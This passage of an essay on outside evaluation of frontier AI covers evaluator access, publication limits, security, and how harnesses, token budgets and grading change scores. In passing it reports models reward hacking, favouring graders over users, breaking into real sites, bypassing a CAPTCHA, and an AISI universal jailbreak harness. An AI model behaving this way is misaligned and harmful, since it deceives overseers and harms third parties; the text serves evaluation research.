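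Some would set the common minimum below AL1, the lowest access level Charnock and colleagues propose. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, suggests that a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough for an evaluator's own tests. It treats a version with limited safety training, which AL1 includes, as an optional extra that "may potentially be helpful".

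Evaluators have also had less time than AL1 specifies. Outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than that with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes a minimum closer to this practice, in which developers would give evaluators a near-final version through an interface at least a week before release. A week is enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed. During a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model, and the evaluator may end up with results for a version that nobody releases.

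A single level can't fully describe what a developer offers, because companies may mix levels. One might give AL3 documents but only a week to read them. Deeper access can partly make up for a short period, since log-probabilities give precise estimates from fewer samples. But one kind of access can't always replace another. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, is very hard to find through queries alone, even for an evaluator who has read everything about the training data.

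Definitions of white-box access also vary. Charnock and colleagues use the term for access to activations, gradients and filters, and grade information about the training data separately. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence institute RUSI, also include the weights, training data and development documents. Two evaluators could therefore both truthfully report white-box access when only one had seen the training data. OpenGL avoided this ambiguity with a public document for each extension name. Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on common access tiers.

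### What developers give, and to whom

The Frontier Model Forum says developers may bring in outsiders to confirm the developer's own evaluation, test the model with different methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. Someone checking a developer's work may need its documents and enough model access to repeat key tests, while someone applying a new method needs more time with the model. The forum's general rule is to share "only the minimum information necessary". This is sensible for security, but in practice the developer decides what is necessary, and it may not know which document would reveal its mistake.

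OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms for evaluators in unusual detail. By default, evaluators get models that OpenAI intends to release. For GPT-5, it also shared early versions and some internal results. Organisations that tested for cyber and biological risks could use the model with and without its safeguards, and several others could read its reasoning traces. OpenAI doesn't name those others, but they probably include METR, whose work Charnock and colleagues cite as an example of such access, and Apollo, which tests models for scheming.

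OpenAI has sometimes offered a review of its methods in place of deeper access. Before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to estimate how dangerous malicious users could make them. Few outside groups could run an experiment of that size, so OpenAI showed evaluators its methods and results and asked for recommendations. It adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. The evaluators improved the experiment but did not provide a second, independent measurement.

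OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK and US government institutes material that other evaluators may not get: several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters work and their known weaknesses. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that the US institute has since added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and that METR has pre-release access at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

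OpenAI's deeper access comes with limits on publication. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It pays evaluators who accept payment, but the payment never depends on the results. METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular have published reports after this review. However, the contract excerpts that OpenAI released treat the output of any unreleased model version as confidential. OpenAI may never release a helpful-only model or an early version, so it has the most control over the results of the deepest tests. One excerpt ends the confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

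The newest kind of access places evaluators inside the company. Anthropic promised embedded evaluators "employee-level access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same on 12 September 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The agreements differ in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six staff spending four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment, under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

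Reports of how deep this access goes seem to conflict. TMTPost's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*, a brief item in Chinese, lists internal models, source code and training data among the things evaluators can consult. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the voluntary pilot but agrees that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. Both accounts could be right, because an evaluator may see much of one system and nothing of another. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody has specified what "employee-level access" includes, and a company's employees don't all have the same access.

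### How unequal access distorts a comparison

Two evaluators can reach different conclusions about equally risky models. In an invented example, developers A and B have models with the same dangerous capability. A's evaluator can only send queries with the safeguards on, and has a 30% chance of finding the capability. B's evaluator can fine-tune a helpful-only version, which raises the chance to 90%. Neither test gives false alarms.

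The most likely outcome is that A's evaluator finds nothing and B's reports a danger, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. The reverse has a probability of only 3%. Someone who read both reports would probably conclude that B's model was more dangerous, even though B had only allowed a better test.

The same difference affects how much a clean report should reassure a reader. Suppose the reader starts with a 20% belief that a model has the capability, and let d be the chance that the test would find it. After a clean report, the probability that the model has it anyway is:

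0.2(1 − d) / [0.2(1 − d) + 0.8]

This is about 15% for A's test, with d = 0.3, and about 2% for B's, with d = 0.9. A clean report on A's model should barely change the reader's mind, although a press release could use the same words for both models, "independent evaluators found no dangerous capability".

These detection rates are made up, and nobody knows the real ones precisely. Deeper access can also make a model look safer. A reasoning trace might show that a model completed an alarming task only by reward hacking, and Charnock and colleagues expect that more time and information would reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. But a developer that cares mainly about its reputation still has an incentive to offer A's kind of access, because it is more likely to produce a clean report.

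### What voluntary access can and cannot buy

An agreed minimum low enough for every developer to accept would miss some of the most useful findings. Apollo Research and OpenAI showed that, as training proceeds, models can increasingly favour what they think their grader wants, even over users' instructions. Researchers need versions of the model from several points in training to see such a trend, and customers never get those. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on things that querying the model cannot reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it runs the model.

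Voluntary access is weak because the developer can end it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises an independence standard called AEF-1 partly because it can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation. Evaluators may worry that they won't be invited back after a harsh report. The LessWrong post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* goes further and describes evaluators as subordinates who depend on developers for access. That is too sweeping for an evaluator with other funding and several developers to study, but the incentive is real, and an evaluator who softened a finding for this reason would be unlikely to disclose it. OpenGL vendors could also drop an extension, but programmers did not lose access to it for publishing a bad review of the graphics card.

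Developers can also choose who gets access, whereas anyone who bought an Nvidia card could use its extensions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that evaluators without existing relationships with companies had limited access. Some selection is legitimate, since a careless evaluator could leak dangerous information. Rules on qualifications could make the choice less arbitrary. Without them, a developer can pick both the evaluator and the questions the evaluator can answer.

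A company may then advertise this access as a sign of safety. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make evaluation results useful now that leading companies have committed to giving evaluators access. The example of A and B shows why its title is right. Access raises the detection rate an evaluator could achieve, but the reader's confidence should depend on the actual rate. An evaluator who has access to every internal system but spends a week on one weak test may still have only a 30% chance of finding the problem. A clean report is also weaker evidence if the developer could have blocked an unfavourable one, however good the test was.

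To judge a result, a reader needs to know what the evaluator examined, what the developer withheld and whether the evaluator was free to publish unfavourable findings. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose the nature of their access. It also asks companies to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree. Apollo has secured part of this from OpenAI, which agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This is a real concession, because the contract excerpts from 2025 treat the agreement's terms as confidential.

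### The security case for less access

Developers have serious reasons to withhold some kinds of access. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including staff of AI companies, and identified seven security risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

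The researchers rate how severe each risk is for six types of access, from ordinary queries to the company's computing infrastructure. Google supported the project. The researchers acknowledge that publicly known risks may differ from potential ones.

Deeper access makes some attacks easier. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's architecture. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and a list of a safety filter's weak points would help criminals. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. Mistakes made outside the developer can cause harm even when the evaluator has no special access to the model's internals. OpenAI describes outside cyber tests in which a misconfigured environment gave models internet access, and a model broke into a real website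 that it mistook for part of the exercise.

Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and that developers can manage most of the risks with measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and document rooms on the company's premises. These measures take staff time, which small teams may not have. The security argument is strongest against sharing weights, since a copy is almost impossible to take back. It is much weaker against providing reasoning traces or turning off filters, because a developer can do both through an interface that it controls and can close. A developer that refuses to do either should have to give a more specific reason than security.

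Security can also justify delaying publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published. A delay is reasonable for a working method of defeating a safeguard, but harder to defend for a finding that the company's tests are poor, because nobody could use that to attack the model.

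Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train on them and make the scores meaningless. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that outside evaluation has to protect the privacy of both sides. Google DeepMind has begun to try this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests that run in cryptographically secure environments. Such tools are still slow for large computations, and some need every party to be online at once. If they become practical enough for all developers to support, companies will find it harder to cite security as a reason for keeping deeper access out of the common minimum.

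## The test setup: how a developer's own harness changes the score

Two evaluators with the same access to the same model can still publish different scores, because each of them has to build a test around it. A score depends on at least five things, so it helps to write it as a function:

S(m, h, b, t, s)

- m is the model, including its exact version and how hard the evaluator asks it to reason.
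- h is the harness around the model.
- b is the budget of time, attempts and tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes).
- t is the set of tasks.
- s is the scoring, including who or what judges the answers and whether a shortcut counts as a success.

Small differences in any of these can matter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks, so the product name alone doesn't determine m. Internet access is a harness setting that can change what a test measures. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) report that when they first ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on a set of software bugs, the models downloaded the published fix in 71% of the attempts.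 Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the connection.

*A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya et al., 2026) describes software that turns all these settings into a single code, called a fingerprint. Runs with different fingerprints used different settings, but even runs with the same fingerprint can produce different scores, because a model's answers vary between runs. Any single score is therefore S plus some noise, and a difference in scores between two harnesses means little until someone has also run the same harness twice to see how much its score varies.

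### How own setups reverse a ranking

Suppose that models A and B take the same tasks with the same scoring. In a common setup, A scores 40% and B scores 48%. Each developer then uses its own harness and budget, and A scores 62% and B 55%. A's lead in the second test splits into two parts:

S(A, own) − S(B, own) = [S(A, common) − S(B, common)] + [A's gain − B's gain]

62 − 55 = (40 − 48) + (22 − 7)

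7 = −8 + 15

Model A trailed model B by 8 points in the common setup but led by 7 when each ran in its own developer's setup. Neither model changed between the two comparisons. The ranking reversed because A's setup added 15 more points than B's did.

If both developers' harnesses had added the same number of points, B would have stayed 8 points ahead. A's developer may have built an excellent harness, B's developer may have put little work into its own, or the common setup may have suited A badly. The four scores aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. If A's harness is excellent, the 62% is the relevant score for a customer who will use A inside it. If the common setup suited A badly, the 8-point deficit was misleading.

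Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found a real reversal of this kind. They ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in four harnesses that accept any model, and ran each model in its developer's own coding tool, Claude Code for Claude and Codex for GPT. On 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the models completed these numbers of tasks:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Lead |
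|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | Claude by 5 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | GPT by 8 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | GPT by 11 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | GPT by 19 |
| Each developer's own | 31 | 35 | GPT by 4 |

With OpenHands as the common harness, Claude led GPT by five tasks. When each developer used its own harness, GPT led by four, because it gained four tasks in Codex and Claude lost five in Claude Code. With any of the other three common harnesses, GPT already led, and switching to the developers' own harnesses narrowed its lead.

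Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so a lead of four or five tasks out of 63 could easily disappear in a second run. The 19-task gap in PI is much less likely to be due to chance.

### Why a harness suits one model and not another

The logs of these runs suggest that a model's score depends heavily on whether the harness tells it about its mistakes. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes leaves the model waiting until the test ends. This happened in 34 runs across two benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra mostly avoided the problem because it set its own limits on more than half of its commands. OpenHands stops a model that keeps repeating a failed action, and this ended 55 runs. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, accounted for 48 of them because it kept leaving out a required part of an editing command.

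Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks Li and colleagues used. In one image-editing task, it made the same error in openJiuwen and PI, and the image program hung. openJiuwen stopped the program after 300 seconds and reported the timeout. Kimi then worked out what was wrong and passed. In PI, Kimi received no message and failed at the 40-minute deadline. A reader who saw only the PI failure might conclude that Kimi couldn't recover from the error.

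The harness can also change behaviour that matters for safety. In another task, GPT-6 Astra reached a CAPTCHA, a check meant to keep automated programs out, and in three harnesses it asked the user to complete it. In two of them, the run ended there with a score of zero. The third, openJiuwen, automatically told the model to continue, twice. The model then transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA, passed the check and earned full marks. A capability test would count that as a success, but a test of whether the model respects such barriers should count it as a failure.

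*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) finds similar effects in tests of whether models follow banking conduct rules. One Qwen model ranked first of four, with 93.6% compliance, in a harness with a reviewer, but last, with 82.1%, in a harness where it had to search for the policy. The confidence intervals of models with adjacent ranks overlap, so the exact order is uncertain, but the Qwen model's drop was statistically significant. A developer that reported only the result with the reviewer could truthfully say its model ranked first.

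### How large the effects are

One of the largest measured effects comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) built a standard harness for it, CORE-Agent, to compare models fairly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in that harness. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team reports that the researcher Nicholas Carlini then showed that the same model scored 78% in Claude Code.

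The older Claude Opus 4.1 instead fell from 51% in CORE-Agent to 42% in Claude Code. It therefore scored higher than the newer model in the common harness but far lower in Claude Code. The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, also shows that Opus 4.5's better result cost little more than half as much as its worse one. Each score comes from a single run, but 36 points is a large gap to attribute to noise.

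The HAL team offers two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered a stronger one. METR (2026) provides some evidence for the second. It measured the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, METR's own simple harness, in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. When METR repeatedly resampled its data to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7% of the time, about what chance would produce. If Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a special advantage, one would expect some sign of it in these results. However, METR used different tasks and says its adaptation of Claude Code was still rough.

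METR's adaptation matters because part of any measured harness effect may come from how well someone connected the harness to the test. Liu and Han mention an earlier comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. An outside evaluator with a week to work may connect a harness less carefully than a developer would usually connect its own.

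Several studies from late 2026 find smaller effects. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the same combinations. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as repeating the run. Switching the model changed 26%. On a set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of their twelve comparisons between two harnesses.

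The exceptions were large and went in both directions. The OpenCode harness trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, but led one of them by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks. The first gap probably arose because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response hit the length limit, and OpenCode didn't. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended at the limit, 33 failed.

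The harness's effect on scores varies as widely across other benchmarks. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether models can organise scattered information, the average effect of each harness was less than one point, while the models' average scores spanned 27.2 points. In *OfficePrism* (2026), a test of office work, the best and worst of five harnesses were 8.6 points apart for a typical model. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex on scientific tasks, and neither harness was consistently better.

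*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how much different harnesses agree on the ranking of models. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, the estimates run from 0.15 for a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 for CORE-Bench. Even on CORE-Bench, the order of two Claude models reversed, so a benchmark that ranks most models reliably can still be badly wrong about one of them.

For a typical model and harness, then, changing the harness moves the score by a few points, and changing the model moves it more. That average offers limited reassurance about proprietary harnesses, because developers publish results for pairings they chose and may have spent months tuning, not for typical ones. Liu and Han cite one study in which researchers trained models on records from one harness, and the models lost as much as 29 points when they moved to another. But developers' own harnesses have not consistently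 been the best. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of three benchmarks, and Codex never gave GPT its highest.

### Budgets and compaction

The clearest evidence on token budgets comes from AISI's two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to attack. One requires 32 steps to take over a corporate network, and the other requires 7 steps to disrupt an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. The larger budget takes money but no particular skill, so a realistic attacker could buy the same improvement.

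Larger token budgets raise scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks in one shared harness, with five attempts per task in each condition. It compared each benchmark's usual budget with a much larger one. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, going from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9. Two other benchmarks, one on software engineering and one on medical advice, gained only 0.3 points each. The gains also varied a lot between models.

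The number of attempts also affected scores, which rose by 6 to 17 points when models could submit another answer and the researchers gave credit if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points if the harness reported whether each answer was correct and 9.3 if it did not. Such feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether a break-in worked, but less so for a doctor asking for a diagnosis.

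Long tasks can exceed a model's limited working memory. One way to handle this is compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of the record of the work with a summary when the record grows too long. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges with compaction. Without it, a test with the same model, tasks and scoring would have understated what the model could do. McFadyen and colleagues used compaction for every model, which kept their comparison even. Since newer models can do more with a long record, a harness without compaction may hold back the newest models the most.

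A fixed token budget also tends to stop models before they finish the hardest tasks. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. According to The Decoder, AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. These are averages, and strong models can use far fewer tokens. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which each take an expert more than eight hours, within 2.5 million tokens.

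### What counts as a success

Changes to the scoring alone can affect a result more than anything else. After Carlini's result on CORE-Bench, the HAL team found that its automatic grader had rejected correct answers, some because of tiny rounding differences. The team also removed one task that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. With these corrections, Opus 4.5's score rose from 78% to 95% without another run. The errors had little effect when the best models scored 20%, and became important only when a model was good enough to reach the affected tasks.

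METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, which roughly halved when METR stopped counting successes from reward hacking, is a moderate case. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained three very different estimates from the same runs:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule
- 71 hours if METR leaves out the attempts that involved cheating
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

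METR doesn't consider any of these three estimates a robust measurement. The 95% interval around the middle one runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, because excluding the cheating removed all the data for several long tasks. METR also thinks that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. A developer's own harness could therefore change a score through h and also change how much the score depends on s. For example, if the harness warned the model against shortcuts, the three estimates might move closer together.

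### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluations starts from the claim that an evaluator wants to support. It distinguishes three kinds of claim:

| Claim | Setup | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Why the setup is realistic, and how much effort and money it took |
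| One model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a set of standard ones chosen beforehand | The shared setup, its cost and its known limitations |
| Safeguards withstand an attack | The strongest attack that a realistic adversary could mount | The safeguards tested, the method of attack and the budget |

In the invented example, A's 62% supports the claim that A can do the tasks. The scores of 40% and 48% support a comparison of the models, at least in that harness. Under the playbook, evaluators may also compare 62% with 55%, but they should label this a comparison of whole systems in different setups. That label would prevent most misunderstandings if it stays with the numbers when someone copies them into a press release.

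AISI's test of the safeguards on GPT-5.5 shows why the last kind of test should include attackers' harnesses. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that gets around safeguards across many requests. They then used Codex to build a harness that inserted the pattern throughout a long conversation and applied it to all the harmful requests OpenAI had supplied. An evaluator who typed in one request at a time would have tested a weaker attack. The playbook also warns that a test with an unrealistically large budget could exaggerate the danger.

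The playbook also calls for the expected cost of each success. If an attack works once in 50 tries and each try costs $20, a success costs $1,000 on average, which many criminals could afford. The 2% success rate alone would make the attack sound harmless. OpenAI leaves open how to choose a harness for testing whether a model tends to misbehave. The CAPTCHA case suggests the choice matters just as much in those tests.

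### Codex as a floor

OpenAI asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline in Codex as a "common floor", because customers are likely to use the models that way. Evaluators can also use other harnesses. METR received a guide to setting up Codex for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The request is a reasonable guard against understating a capability. An evaluator who builds a plain harness in a few days may leave out compaction or a good editing tool. If the model then fails a dangerous task, the failure is weak evidence of what an ordinary subscriber could do with Codex. OpenAI also deserves credit for making a request that tends to raise scores on dangerous tasks. It has some interest in low scores there, since high ones can bring stricter safeguards and delay a release.

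The evidence that Codex raises scores is mixed. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra completed 35 tasks in Codex and 31 in OpenHands, but 38 in PI, a much simpler harness. METR compared GPT-5's performance in Codex and in Triframe, METR's own harness, in which several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. Codex scored higher in only 14.5% of the resampled datasets, so it was probably no better. METR noticed that GPT-5 in Codex sometimes addressed a user who wasn't there, and suggested that a tool designed for conversation may suit unattended tests less well. An evaluator who treats Codex as sufficient could therefore miss a capability that a simple harness would reveal.

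The request also makes a developer's product part of the measurement, and updates to that product complicate comparisons over time. OpenAI, for example, updated Codex alongside GPT-6 Astra. If an evaluator ran an older GPT model in the old Codex and GPT-6 Astra in the new one, the difference between the scores would include the improvement in Codex. The evaluator can remove that effect by running both models in the same version of Codex. Codex is open source, so evaluators can keep an old copy. If a harness ran only on the developer's servers, they would depend on the developer to keep the old version available.

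The playbook goes further and suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. OpenAI decides how Codex changes and can train its models to work well with it. Rivals have no control over those changes and less reason to train their models for Codex. So far Codex hasn't given GPT-6 Astra an obvious advantage, since the model did better outside Codex. But OpenAI could create an advantage at any time, and a standard shouldn't depend on it choosing not to. A neutral body could reduce the risk by choosing which version of Codex to use, or by using several harnesses from different makers and reporting how far the rankings agree.

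Codex and Claude Code can both run other companies' models, whereas ATI's card could not run Nvidia's drawing path in Doom 3. Liu and Han needed a compatibility layer to connect some of those models to Claude Code, but an evaluator can often get the missing score by running B's model in A's harness, and so find out how much of A's lead came from the harness.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time-horizon method, which uses software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, is a good example of a common setup that changed in public. To estimate a horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If T is the time a person needs and H is the model's time horizon, the chance of success is approximately:

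p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^β)

The exponent β describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When a task's length T equals the model's horizon H, the model has a 50% chance of success whatever the value of β. A model with a horizon of 2 hours and β = 1 has a 25% chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person 6 hours.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR announced two changes to this setup at once. It enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, raising the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and published the old and new figures side by side. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5.

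Because both the tasks (t) and part of the harness (h) had changed, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect to find out which change had moved the estimates. The estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes in Vivaria to 78 in Inspect, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. These figures have wide margins of error. METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the change, and that the new tasks and random noise explained most of it.

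The new tasks also changed the trend. Since 2023, the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 165 days by the old estimates and every 131 days by the new ones. Because METR had published both versions, readers could see that the faster pace came from a change in measurement. If METR had quietly applied the new setup only to new models, readers could easily have mistaken the change for faster progress.

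METR could not rerun all 33 models for which it had old estimates, since some of the other 19 were no longer publicly available. Evaluators can change a common setup without breaking comparisons over time only if they can still get the old models, and developers decide when to withdraw them.

Newer estimates don't all use the same harness. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first tries a model on a small set of practice tasks and uses the results to choose among harnesses such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex. METR then runs the model six times on each of the main tasks. It chooses the harness the same way for every model, which gives each one a fair chance to perform well. If METR instead ran every harness on the main tasks and kept the best score, it would partly be selecting for luck, and models with more harnesses to choose from would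 benefit more.

### When a common harness hides a danger

When AISI measures models' cyber time horizons, it limits them to 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple harness. It acknowledges that both choices understate what the models can do, but accepts this because the results remain comparable across models. Without the token limit, the newest models would succeed so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

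Such a limit can hide a model's ability to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to The Decoder, no model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In a common setup with a limit of 10 million, every model would have failed. The results would be comparable, but they would suggest that none of the models could take over the network. With larger budgets, the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

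Giving every model the same small token budget can also distort the comparison. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gain more from a large budget, so a small one makes successive generations look more alike than they are. They recommend reporting the score at every budget up to a high limit. This doesn't require a separate run for each budget, because one long run also provides the scores for smaller ones. If a model solves a task after 12 million tokens, the evaluator can count it as a failure at 10 million and a success at 20 million. These scores are imperfect, because a model may behave differently when it is told that little of its budget remains.

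Evaluators can't do the same with harnesses, because each harness needs its own run. METR says a time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and some outside evaluators have had a week or less with a model before its release. An evaluator with only a week may have to choose between reporting a common-setup result and a stronger one, instead of reporting both. The choice should depend on what decision the result will inform. If a company is about to release a model that might help attackers, the evaluator should run the strongest realistic setup first, using the developer's harness if it works best. A ranking against competitors can wait until after the release, when anyone can run the models side by side.

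## The results record: common fields and custom fields

Most readers learn about an evaluator's setup only from the results record. If the record leaves something out, they may not be able to tell why two scores differ. *Every Eval Ever* recounts an early example in which Meta's LLaMA 65B, a model from 2023, had two published scores, 63.7 and 48.8, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One score came from a testing program called HELM and the other from one called lm-eval-harness, and readers learned the reason for the difference from a blog post.

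Both scores are long out of date, but the same problem arises with any missing setting. If an unrecorded setting could account for 15 points, roughly the LLaMA figure, a 10-point lead on MMLU doesn't show which model is better. If the records include the setting, the reader can at least check whether it was the same for both models.

### What a shared record contains

A machine-readable record is a file of labelled values, such as "temperature: 0", that a program can sort and compare. By May 2026, *Every Eval Ever* had collected more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 different reporting formats. Its schema, the list of fields that a record may contain, has these main parts:

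| Part of the record | Required | Optional | Place for custom information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | Schema version, identifier, time of the record's creation, source, testing software, model, results | Time of the test, link to the individual answers | None at this level |
| Each score | Benchmark name, source of the questions, how to read the metric, score | Settings for generating the answers | "Additional details" within the settings |
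| Each individual answer, in a separate optional file | Identifiers, type of interaction, question, how the software found the answer, its score | Tokens, speed, errors | "Metadata" |

The settings for generating answers are optional, although readers need them to compare scores. They include the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, and the maximum length of an answer. The project keeps its requirements low because a strict standard would exclude many existing results. On average across the 31 formats, with each format weighted equally, the temperature and the length limit each appear in only 23% of rows. Across all rows, without that weighting, more than 98% of results omit the service that ran the model or list it as unknown.

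A field could enter the schema only if an existing framework or publication already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected others could report it too. Contributors moved other fields to "additional details" or left them out. A developer's private test can still have an ordinary entry, because the schema lets a contributor mark the source of the questions as private. But a measurement that only one company can make would probably fail the third condition, so it would have to go into "additional details".

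The labels inside "additional details" are not standardized. The software that converts lm-eval-harness results uses the field to store the number of worked examples in the prompt, under the label "num_fewshot". If another contributor calls the same number "shots", a program that searches for "num_fewshot" will miss it and can't compare the two files' values.

Common fields need exact definitions too. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. If L is the total prediction error over the text, then:

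perplexity = e^(L/N)

N can be the number of tokens or the number of words. For Llama-2-7B, the same L gives a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Researchers often use perplexity to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. If they measured the original per token and an undamaged compressed copy per word, perplexity would rise from 5.47 to 8.79 and they would wrongly conclude that compression had damaged the model. *Every Eval Ever* stores per-token and per-word perplexity under different names.

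Records of individual answers can reveal problems that don't show in the overall scores. *Every Eval Ever* reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the new answers with the official ones. For one benchmark, both sets of records had 1,000 examples with identical numbering, but none of the questions matched. An update to a data-handling library had changed the order of the rows from which HELM drew its sample. The mismatch was detectable because each record includes a code computed from the question and its reference answer.

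On another benchmark, the official record gave a model called Pythia a score of zero and showed only empty answers. Pythia had generated text each time, but its output began with a line break, which HELM treated as the end of the answer. The shared record showed the empty answers but not their cause, so the team had to search HELM's own files to find it.

### Signals for missing information

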